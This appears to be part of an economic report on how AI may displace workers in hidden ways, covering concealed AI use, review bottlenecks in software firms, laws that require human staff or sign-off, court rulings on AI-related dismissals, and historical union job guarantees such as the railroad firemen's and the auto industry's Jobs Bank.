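An executive at another company found that employees didn't want to reveal how much time AI was saving them because they hoped to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Ten hours is a quarter of a normal working week, the same share as in the office of ten at the start of this section. A private equity manager suspected that some staff at the fund's portfolio companies were working half days. Both accounts come from bosses who were partly guessing, and neither is a measurement.

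Some people hide how they use AI without working any less. Mark, an assistant at a law firm, used AI to draft better letters than his colleagues wrote. When two partners asked how he did it, he refused to explain because he saw the method as his competitive advantage. The firm still got the better letters and lost only the chance to teach his method to everyone else.

Larger and more careful studies confirm that people conceal AI use. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, over half of the employees who used AI at work admitted hiding it. The same year, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University published four experiments with about 4,400 participants. Compared with people who imagined using another software tool at work, those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier and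 less competent, and were less willing to tell their managers. Other participants did judge AI users more harshly. These studies do not show how many hours people save by using AI, or whether they spend those hours on more work.

Employees also have good reasons to keep quiet about time they save. One interviewee in Anthropic's study compared helping to automate their job to building their own coffin. A department head who reports that a quarter of the team's time is free may lose a quarter of the budget.

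However, AI makes idle time easier to detect. Some supervisors in the study began each day by reading AI-generated reports on every employee's workload and error rate, and could immediately ask why someone had slowed down in a particular hour. Hidden slack may therefore be harder to maintain than it was with earlier office technology, at least where employers monitor work this closely.

### When human attention is scarce

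Anthropic's study of its own staff, a month earlier, points the other way. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, used records of AI use, employment and output at the company, which had reorganized much of its work around AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. By August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

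*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a busy workplace. Over six months, the number of code changes that software engineers saved increased fivefold. The share of Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent, and the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year before. Agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, but this is weaker evidence of busyness than it seems, because agents also wait while their users are asleep or away.

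People whose tasks disappeared often moved to other work. One team wrote short texts for the company's website until AI took over that work in the spring, then switched to writing prompts and tests for Claude. In 2026, employees with at least a year at the company were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025.

Anthropic is a poor guide to most employers, however. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), it tripled in size in a year, and a firm growing that fast can easily find other work for its staff. It also had a stake in the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before the company's expected stock market listing.

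Independent researchers found a similar strain at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before they go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

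A developer's output rose about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept growing with experience. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The new pull requests were larger than the old ones, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests.

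None of this suggests that employees had spare time. But the company was unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on use, and He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. It has also publicly demanded twice the output, so employees there were unlikely to have much slack.

Companies can write code much faster without delivering much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Automatic code completion increased saved changes by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. Releases, the finished versions that reach users, rose by only 30 percent.

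Quartz (2026) reports that developers using conversational assistants wrote 741 percent more lines of code, but submitted only 65 percent more for review and released only 20 percent more software. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps but no rise in total app use, even though the people making those apps may have been fully occupied.

### How a bottleneck divides a workforce

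Suppose a team has eight coders and two reviewers. Each coder writes five changes a week and each reviewer can check 20, so the team releases 40. AI then doubles the coders' speed but not the reviewers'.

| Situation | Coders | Reviewers | Changes written | Changes released | Lost if a coder leaves | Gained if a reviewer joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
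| AI doubles coding speed | 8 | 2 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| One coder becomes a reviewer | 7 | 3 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

In the second row, the team still has ten people and its coders write twice as much, but it releases no more changes than before. Four coders could now write all 40 changes, so the other four are surplus, however busy they are. The marginal product of a coder has fallen from five changes to zero, while an extra reviewer would now add 20 instead of none.

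In the third row, moving one coder to reviewing raises releases by half and cuts surplus coders from four to one. This assumes that customers want 60 changes and that the coder can review. MIT Sloan, describing research by Demirer and colleagues, similarly notes that the gains depend on whether AI eases the later stages as well as the first.

Real workplaces are more flexible than the table. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. It is zero when inputs work only in fixed proportions, like the coders and reviewers above, and it exceeds one when they replace each other easily. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it is 0.25 between AI and human effort in software. If the two inputs matter equally at the start, a standard formula for output with that elasticity is

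*Y* = (½*A*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3),

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, and both begin at one. Raising *A* by 180 percent raises output by only 24 percent. With *H* unchanged, even unlimited AI could not raise it by more than 26 percent. Meanwhile the marginal product of human effort rises to about 2.4 times what it was.

That gain goes to people who do what AI cannot. Beginners often miss out, because checking AI's work takes experience. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires between early 2025 and 2026, although the technical workforce kept growing.

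The reviewers' advantage may not last either. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review overtook human review within months, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat. Human review may still have benefits that this rate does not measure, such as teaching colleagues how the program works. But if machines can check the code just as well, the company would have little reason to keep a reviewer who approves everything unless a rule required a human signature.

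## Which laws require a person where a machine could do the work?

The number of jobs a staffing rule saves depends on what the rule specifies. If a law required a human signature, the code reviewer who approves everything would keep a job. But the law would probably not specify how long each review must take, so one reviewer could end up signing for the whole company.

| Kind of rule | Example | What it fixes | What the employer can still cut |
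|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum crew | Two people on a freight train | People per train or flight | The number of trains or flights |
| Licensed signature | An auditor approving a company's accounts | Who approves the work | Everyone who prepares it |
| Human review of automated decisions | A doctor checking an insurer's refusal to pay | That a person looks at certain decisions | Staff who handled the other decisions, and the time spent on each review |
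| Limit on dismissal | A court finding that AI is no ground for firing someone | The cost of removing a current employee | The post, once that employee leaves |

A staffing rule also makes it harder to say which workers are surplus. If a train cannot legally leave without a conductor, the railroad has good reason to keep paying the full wage, however little the conductor does on board, because it would lose the whole trip without one. To tell whether a machine has taken over the work, one has to ask what would happen without the rule.

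### Trains, cockpits and gasoline pumps

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The two who remain are an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the train and deals with dispatchers and breakdowns. No federal regulation set a minimum crew size until 2024, so the current rule protects only the two remaining jobs.

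The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began considering a minimum crew size after July 2013, when an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. In 2016 it proposed a two-person minimum, but it withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. A federal court threw out the withdrawal, and the agency issued the two-person rule in April 2024. Eight railroads and trade groups sued. The Trump administration defended the rule, and on August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their challenge by two votes to one.

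Opponents still dispute the safety case. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that no substantial data show a need for the second person. The FRA's supporters can point to an accident at Casselton, North Dakota, where a crew of several people kept an oil fire from spreading. A conductor who is needed once in ten thousand trips looks unnecessary on the rest, and because serious accidents are rare, accident statistics are a poor measure of the job's value.

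The rule also allows exceptions. Smaller railroads may keep one-person crews that they were already running two years before it took effect, and may start new ones by notifying the FRA if they carry no hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval, which it grants if one person would be at least as safe as two. Better automation could let them meet that test.

Congress has considered writing the requirement into law, which would make it harder for a later administration to drop. In May, a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add a rail safety measure that includes a two-person mandate to a large transport bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). The full House had not voted on the bill by November 6, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress.

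Even a firm two-person crew rule fixes only the number of people per train. Railroads can still carry more freight per crew member by running fewer, longer trains. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office reported that average train length at two large railroads had grown by about 25 percent since 2008.

From 1948, a stricter American rule required a flight engineer on airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. This third crew member looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. In 1965 regulators replaced the weight limit with a test of whether the crew could handle the workload, and in 1967 they certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots. The pilots' union kept demanding a third person, and United flew its 737s with three pilots into the early 1980s.

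The dispute ended in July 1981, when a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets. The Boeing 767 entered service with two pilots in 1982. Once the rule was gone, the job of flight engineer lasted about as long as the older aircraft that required it. Delta and Northwest kept flying the three-person Boeing 727 until 2003.

The two-pilot minimum is still in force. In 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency finished a study of flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise and concluded that it could not show this was as safe as current practice.

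A 1949 New Jersey law bars drivers from pumping their own gasoline, originally on grounds of fire safety. Oregon, the only other state with a general ban, lifted it in 2023. New Jersey's was still in force in 2025, although drivers in other states fill their own tanks. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73 percent of New Jersey residents preferred to have someone else pump their gas.

The ban on self-service gas protects only some attendants' jobs. The economists Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek compared American stations between 1977 and 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than full-service ones. On that estimate, ending the ban would remove roughly one attendant in four. Stations might now cut more, because self-service stations then still needed someone to take payment and many pumps now have card readers.

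The outcomes probably differed partly because of who paid. A few airlines bore the whole cost of the flight engineer and had a strong reason to fight the rule, while in New Jersey the cost is spread over millions of drivers, most of whom like the service.

### How many jobs does a signature protect?

In an audit team of ten, nine people might prepare the file and one licensed partner sign it. If AI takes over the preparation, a law requiring the signature protects only the partner's job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulation in Indian accounting reserves tasks such as signing off statutory audits for people, while software increasingly reads the invoices, reconciles the bank statements and fills in the tax returns.

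Growing demand is also less likely to protect the nine. Cheaper reports may attract more buyers, but companies buy statutory audits because the law requires them to, and it generally requires only one a year, whatever the price.

The partner's own job depends on how long each signature takes. If a firm handles *F* files a month, a review takes *t* hours and a full-time employee works *H* hours a month, the rule supports

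*N* = *F* × *t* / *H* jobs.

Take the ten report writers again, each working 160 hours a month, and suppose that AI now drafts all 100 reports.

| Rule | Human hours a month | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified person must write each report by hand | 1,600 | 10 |
| A qualified person must sign, and spends four hours checking | 400 | 2.5 |
| A qualified person must sign, and spends 30 minutes checking | 50 | 0.3 |
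| A qualified person must sign, and spends one minute checking | 1.7 | 0.01 |

A signature requirement would keep all ten writers employed only if reviewing and signing each report took 16 hours, as long as writing one used to take. The law rarely sets a minimum time for this.

A Swedish trial measured how much reading work AI could remove while a radiologist still examined every mammogram. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The trial, reported by Kristina Lång and colleagues in *The Lancet Oncology* (2023), assigned more than 80,000 women either to that standard procedure or to one in which AI sorted the scans first, so that most went to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. The AI procedure reduced the number of readings by 44 percent, with no fewer cancers found. The radiologists still exercised judgment, and a hospital short of them would benefit from the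 change without having surplus radiologists.

Doctors at the American insurer Cigna used much less judgment in refusing claims, according to a 2023 report by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. They rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna disputed the account. On those figures, signing all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's working time over the two months. At ten minutes a claim, the same work would have occupied more than 150 doctors.

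Liability can stop a required review from shrinking to a signature. An engineer who seals the plans for a bridge can lose their license, and may be sued, if the bridge fails, so they have good reason to read the plans. The engineer is worth paying even when the software is usually right, because someone has to be accountable when it is wrong. Where the signer risks nothing, the employer can treat the signature as a formality.

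### Laws written with AI in mind

Several American states have recently reserved tasks for people. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling and notes, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and a professional must approve any treatment plan it drafts. Violators face fines of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar law that summer. These laws work almost like minimum-crew rules, because a therapist must be present for the whole session and cannot see more clients by reviewing AI output faster. They protect therapists' jobs far better than those of the office staff who book appointments.

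Laws on health insurance are narrower. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial using independent medical judgment. Both laws let insurers approve claims automatically. An insurer that denies 10 percent of its claims therefore needs a person only for those, and may not need the staff who used to approve the rest.

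Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The article sets a minimum number of people only for systems that identify someone by remote biometrics, such as facial recognition, where at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

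These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 14 can therefore explain very little about employment so far.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by a machine. Employers could try to comply by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

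### Does the reviewer add anything?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies from around the world. Some banned decisions made by a machine alone, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green compared these requirements with experiments on how people use algorithmic advice and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and often cannot tell good ones from bad.

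Green concluded that such policies can do harm because having a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts blame for its errors to front-line staff. He proposed that before a public body approves an algorithm, the agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works.

Later evidence partly supports Green. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, mainly because they accepted the machine's answers automatically. Most of those experiments used simple systems that predate the current generation, and the results varied widely. Reviewers may also lose their skills as they get used to AI. In one study, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before AI assistance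 was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterward. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

Two replies accept much of the diagnosis but not all of Green's conclusions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone may also be there to take responsibility, to treat the people affected with dignity, to slow a process down, or, in what they call a "warm body" role, to preserve human jobs. A reviewer who never catches an error may still serve these other purposes.

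Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), would keep human oversight and add checks on the people doing it, such as group decisions and limited terms. That would require more people than having one person sign off. Green's approach could require fewer, since an agency that showed its reviewers were useless might have to give up either the reviewers or the algorithm.

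### Can AI justify a dismissal?

The Next Web notes that every US state except Montana lets employers dismiss workers for any reason that no statute prohibits, and that no statute prohibits replacing them with AI. Courts in several other countries have now had to decide whether replacement by AI justifies dismissal.

The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the best-known ruling in April 2026. A worker surnamed Zhou joined a technology company in November 2022 to check the output of AI models, at 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that AI models later took over the job. The company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan and, when he refused, dismissed him with 311,695 yuan in compensation. Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract when a major change in objective circumstances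 makes the contract impossible to perform. The court held that adopting AI, unlike a merger or a relocation, was not such a change, and that a 40 percent pay cut was not a reasonable offer.

An earlier Beijing case had the same outcome. Liu collected map data by hand from 2009 until the company switched to automated collection and dismissed him in December 2024. L&E Global's *China* (2026), a note from an alliance of employment law firms, reports that an arbitration panel and two courts all found the dismissal wrongful. They reasoned that adopting AI was the company's own business decision and that the company could have foreseen that technology would change.

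But Chinese courts disagree. L&E Global also describes a Shanghai case in which a retailer abolished a data analyst's post in 2017 after installing conventional business software. The court accepted this as a major change and upheld the dismissal, partly because the analyst had turned down a job of the same rank and pay. Offering a comparable job improves an employer's chances, at least in Shanghai.

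European rulings on dismissals involving AI have so far depended on the employer's finances. In November 2025, the Rome tribunal upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer whose company was reorganizing because of an economic crisis. A manager had partly taken over the designer's work with the help of AI (Rosati 2026, *Quando l'intelligenza artificiale entra nel licenziamento*). The court found the reorganization genuine (Bellini and Nigro 2026, *Ammesso l'impiego di sistemi di IA nella riorganizzazione aziendale*). A Spanish regional high court similarly upheld a translation firm's dismissal of an employee after 17 years. Machine translation had transformed the industry, leaving the firm with falling sales and losses (L&E Global 2026, *Spain*).

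The Hangzhou court made the same distinction when it noted that the company had not cited downsizing or operating difficulties, in a passage quoted by OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026). Limits on dismissal therefore tend to protect workers at profitable firms, which can afford to keep them, and to weaken when a firm is in trouble.

These rulings also tend to make dismissal more expensive without forbidding it. Zhou asked for more money, not for his job back. The company had offered him about 12.5 months' pay. On the earlier assumptions about dismissal costs, keeping a worker who no longer contributes anything costs 50 months' pay, so the company would still have saved money by dismissing Zhou for twice what it offered. If dismissal costs 12.5 months' pay, it saves money only when the worker's contribution has permanently fallen more than a quarter below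 the wage. The rulings could therefore preserve many partly displaced jobs, but few that AI has taken over completely. Because they protect the employee and not the post, the employer can leave the post empty after a resignation.

### How much employment do these rules cover?

Nobody seems to have counted the jobs covered by these laws, but official US figures allow a rough estimate for crew rules. The country has roughly 100,000 airline pilots, 130,000 flight attendants and 75,000 train engineers and conductors, together about 0.2 percent of its approximately 159 million payroll jobs. Adding about a million childcare workers, because states limit the number of children per adult, brings the share to around 0.8 percent. Including nurses in California hospitals and a few other groups would raise it somewhat. Hardly any of these people work in offices, where AI can do the most.

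Signature rules cover more workers but do less to preserve jobs. A little over a fifth of employed Americans have an occupational license, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is an upper limit on the share of workers whose jobs these rules could protect, since it includes hairdressers and electricians, whose work AI barely affects, and a license controls who may do a job without fixing how many people must do it. Licensing also doesn't cover the support staff who prepare files for licensed colleagues to sign.

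Measures of AI exposure do not settle the question either. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) rates how much of each task people will keep, but its rating combines the need for legal authority with the need for physical presence, trust and expert judgment. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) splits 923 American occupations into 2,087 activities and caps the automation score at 0.3 out of 1 for any activity that carries a severe risk of litigation. The cap is an assumption about how employers respond to liability, not a measurement of what the law requires. Even under that cap, AI could take over almost a third of such an activity, and the law seldom requires employers to fill the time this frees.

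## What happened when contracts kept paying workers whom machines had replaced?

A union contract can go further than most staffing laws and require an employer to keep paying particular people after a machine has taken over their work. American railroads, ports, newspapers and carmakers all signed such contracts in the twentieth century. These are the closest precedents for hidden displacement by AI because technology had removed the work permanently, whereas work usually returns after a recession.

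### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive shoveled coal and tended the fire. A diesel locomotive has no fire to tend, but in February 1937 most American railroads agreed with the firemen's union to put a fireman on diesel passenger trains and on most other diesels weighing more than 90,000 pounds. The promise cost them very little at the time because they owned few diesels. Emergency Board No. 208, a panel that President Reagan appointed, gives the railroads' own figures in its *Report to the President* (1985). In 1937 the major companies had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, and six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels.

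The cost grew as the railroads replaced steam engines with diesels, a change they completed around 1959. That year they demanded the right to decide when to use a fireman. A presidential commission studied the dispute for 13 months and concluded in 1962 that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. In August 1963, Congress sent the question to binding arbitration to prevent a national strike. TIME called this the first peacetime arbitration Congress had imposed.

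In November the arbitrators ruled that freight and yard diesels rarely needed a fireman, but they let the union keep one on 10 percent of those crews. The terms for each fireman depended mainly on length of service. Those with two years or less lost their jobs at once and received severance pay. Those with two to ten years could stay until the railroad offered them a comparable job, with their earnings guaranteed for five years after the move. Firemen with more than ten years kept their jobs.

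According to Emergency Board No. 177's *Report to the President* (1970), the arbitrators rejected the charge that firemen were "being paid to do nothing" and found that they did useful work. Firemen helped watch the track, made repairs while the train was moving and could relieve the engineer. Their marginal product had probably fallen to a small fraction of the wage without reaching zero.

The arbitrators' decision expired in March 1966 because Congress had limited it to two years. By then the railroads had eliminated about 18,000 firemen's jobs, roughly 60 percent of the jobs the decision covered. Courts let those cuts stand but blocked further cuts under the expired decision. In 1970 the railroads still employed about 20,000 firemen and spent $179 million a year on them, or about $9,000 each. The union wanted most of the 18,000 jobs back. The railroads calculated that restoring them all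 would raise the cost of firemen to $412 million, about two thirds of the industry's net operating income in 1969.

The two sides settled in July 1972 by turning the job into a training position. The agreement, which the United Transportation Union reprinted as *National Training Agreement* (1997), required newly hired firemen to start training as engineers within a year. The railroads no longer had to put a fireman on any particular freight or yard crew, but the existing firemen stayed.

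About 5,000 railroad firemen's jobs were left in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. That summer the firemen's committees voted 46 to 43 against a national contract that could have sent the future of their jobs to arbitration. Emergency Board No. 208 then recommended ending the job by attrition, and a national agreement did so that October. The panel noted that the union had kept the positions for 22 years after arbitrators found them unnecessary. Its reasons for acting then included deregulation and the railroads' loss of freight to trucks.

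Firemen's jobs fell from 20,000 to 5,000 over 15 years, an average decline of about 9 percent a year, partly through promotions to engineer. The displacement would also have been hard to see in the industry's total employment. Emergency Board No. 164, which heard a related dispute that began in December 1963, reported that the firemen's union represented about 27,800 of the major railroads' 670,000 employees, or 4.1 percent.

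### Dockworkers and containers

Longshoremen used to load and unload ships largely by hand, in gangs whose size the union contract fixed. In October 1960 the Pacific Coast union gave up many of these rules in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers could now bring in labor-saving machinery, and no rule could oblige them to hire "unnecessary men". In return they promised to pay $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million they had already set aside, the fund came to $29 million.

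Part of the money guaranteed longshoremen a minimum number of paid hours a week, and the rest went to benefits such as early pensions. The guarantee applied when new methods reduced the available hours but not when trade was slow, which is the opposite of labor hoarding. The contract also limited the employers' risk, because payments would shrink if the fund ran short.

*Mechanization on the Waterfront*, from the San Francisco local history archive FoundSF, estimates that employers saved about $200 million from the bargain between 1960 and 1966, nearly seven times what they paid into the fund.

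That agreement ended in 1966, before containers had done most of their damage to dock employment. By 1971 they had sharply reduced the work available, and 15,000 longshoremen went on strike. The strike closed the Pacific ports for a total of 134 days, according to *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1974). The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to eligible workers in the senior class and 18 hours to those in the junior class. Employers again capped their liability, at $5.2 million a year, or about $350 for each longshoreman. That was enough to cover a few idle weeks but not to support a large surplus of workers.

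A tax on containers that outsiders packed near the ports was supposed to help pay for this guarantee. A federal judge struck the tax down in May 1972, and another ruling in June weakened the union's claim to pack the containers itself. The contract could therefore protect the longshoremen's pay but not keep the work on the docks. In 1973 the employers promised not to reduce the registered workforce before July 1975 except by normal attrition or by agreement with the union. The previous contract had already added to attrition by lowering the compulsory retirement age from 68 to 65.

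New York's port employers made a more open-ended promise. From the mid-1960s, their guaranteed annual income plan topped up an eligible longshoreman's wages and unemployment benefits to a fixed yearly minimum. The guarantee began at 1,600 hours' pay and later rose to 2,080, or 40 hours a week all year. In a 1986 appeals court opinion, Judge Mahoney explained that the plan was meant to soften the widespread unemployment that came with containers.

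New York wrote the arrangement into its licensing system. Longshoremen who don't work enough days in the port can lose their place on the official register. But under the statute, which the New York State Senate publishes, the regulator must count guaranteed pay as actual work, so days when a longshoreman had nothing to unload could still help him stay registered. The plan lasted for decades, and the *NYSA ILA NY Agreement 2004 2010*, the contract between the port's employers and its union, still lists a fund for it.

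Air Freight News credits the Pacific ports' early acceptance of machinery with much of their later growth, which East and Gulf Coast ports did not match. The effect of machinery is hard to separate from that of geography, because trade with Asia was booming at the time and naturally passed through the Pacific ports.

### New York's newspaper printers

Newspaper printers set type on Linotype machines, which cast each line of text in hot metal. Computers and photographic typesetting made most of that work unnecessary. For years the New York printers' union, led by Bertram Powers, kept the new equipment out or demanded a high price for accepting it. TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that the *New York Post* gave up on a typesetting computer after the union insisted on half the wage savings.

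By 1974 the union could still cause the publishers trouble, but it could no longer shut down their papers. When it struck the *Daily News* that May, the paper managed to print two million copies a day without its printers, according to History of Information. On July 29 the publishers and the union signed an agreement that let the papers automate fully. In return, the publishers guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at *The New York Times*, as History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* reports.

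The printers approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, although it would radically shrink their union, according to TIME's *New York Goes Modern*. The *Times* printed its last issue set on Linotype machines on July 2, 1978. The machines were gone within four years, but the job guarantee covered the printers for the rest of their careers.

Printers elsewhere made similar bargains. According to the APWU (2003), the American postal workers' union, the *Washington Post* had about 1,000 printers in 1974, when they signed a contract guaranteeing them lifetime jobs. Detroit's newspapers promised their typographers the same that year. Such a guarantee depends on the union remaining strong enough to enforce it, and it gave the typographers little protection after a strike in the 1990s. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan source that sided with the strikers, reports that 75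 typographers had been called back to work by early 1999. The settlement that year offered buyouts, and management planned not to replace anyone who left.

### The carmakers' Jobs Bank

The United Auto Workers (UAW) negotiated the Jobs Bank with General Motors, Ford and Chrysler in 1984, after losing 500,000 jobs in the recession of the late 1970s and early 1980s. The carmakers wanted the union to accept robots and more flexible production. According to *Cost of Jobs Bank 2005-2008* (2008), a repost of an October 2005 *Detroit News* article, the companies guaranteed pay and benefits to members who lost their jobs to new technology or plant restructuring. Most entered the bank only after using up their unemployment benefits, which the companies supplemented.

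As on the Pacific docks, the guarantee did not cover a slump. Milne-Tyte (2009), in *GM ends its jobs bank program*, reported that workers qualified if they had lost their jobs for any reason except falling car sales. They received about 90 percent of their salary, or nearly 100 percent according to other accounts, while GM looked for other work for them inside the company. Workers could turn down any job outside their line of work or more than 50 miles from their old plant, according to *GM, UAW cut deal on jobs bank*.

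The scheme assumed that the companies would have vacancies to offer. In The Vindicator's *After two decades, jobs bank on notice*, Gary Chaison, a professor of industrial relations, said he thought neither side had expected the bank to become a worry, because both believed demand would keep the American plants busy. Instead, the companies shrank. Assembly Magazine collected estimates that in the mid-2000s GM had 5,000 to 6,000 people in the bank at a cost of up to $800 million a year, while Chrysler had about 2,500 and Ford about 1,100. At $800 million, GM's cost was $130,000 to $160,000 a year for each worker, including benefits. The *Detroit News* put the cost of the bank at $4.2 billion from 2005 to 2008.

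Before the financial crisis, a single GM buyout program, open to its whole union workforce, cut the number of workers in the Jobs Bank by about 75 percent. On December 3, 2008, as the carmakers asked Congress for help, the UAW agreed to suspend the Jobs Bank. The federal government then made ending the program a condition of $17.4 billion in rescue loans, according to Workforce's *UAW Agrees to Drop Jobs Bank at General Motors* (2009). On February 2, 2009, GM moved its last 1,600 Jobs Bank workers to state unemployment pay and company benefits, which together came to about 72 percent of their normal wages.

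### How long the guarantees lasted

| Workers | Number covered | How long it lasted | Who paid | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive firemen | About 30,000 freight and yard jobs in 1963 | 1937 to the mid-1980s | Railroads | Severance and transfers from 1964 to 1966, then attrition |
| Pacific Coast dockworkers | About 15,000 in 1971 | 1960 to 1966, with a new guarantee from 1972 | Port employers, up to a fixed limit | First fund expired on schedule; workforce shrank by attrition |
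| New York dockworkers | Eligible registered longshoremen | Mid-1960s to at least the 2004–2010 contract | Port employers | Still in the contract four decades later |
| New York newspaper printers | 1,785 | From 1974, for each printer's career | Publishers | Attrition |
| Detroit car workers | About 9,000 in the mid-2000s | 1984 to 2009 | Carmakers | Buyouts, then crisis |

Contract protections for particular workers usually lasted for decades, because that is how long it takes a workforce to retire. A workforce normally shrinks faster because people also resign, but workers with guaranteed pay have little reason to. Someone who left the Jobs Bank for another employer gave up the most secure wage in the industry.

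Buyouts work because the guarantee costs the employer more than it is worth to the worker. Suppose a car worker is ten years from retirement, produces nothing, and is guaranteed $5,000 a month on condition that he does not take another job. If he could earn $3,000 a month elsewhere, staying makes him $2,000 a month better off, or $240,000 over the ten years, ignoring interest. The guarantee costs the company $600,000 over the same period. Any lump sum between those two figures leaves both sides better off. A deal is harder to reach when the worker has worse prospects elsewhere. If his skills are worth nothing to other employers, he should hold out for close to the full $600,000. AI could make buyouts expensive in this way if it reduces demand for an occupation everywhere at once.

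A crisis ended the Jobs Bank early because its cost had no effective limit and fell on three companies that were all losing business. The Pacific Coast employers knew the maximum they could owe, and their trade was growing. The railroads fall between the two. They kept thousands of surplus firemen through the 1970s, when the government still controlled most of their rates, and pushed hardest to eliminate those jobs after deregulation let truckers and other railroads compete for their customers. This fits the earlier evidence that slack shrinks when competition grows.

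### Why the guarantees left out newcomers

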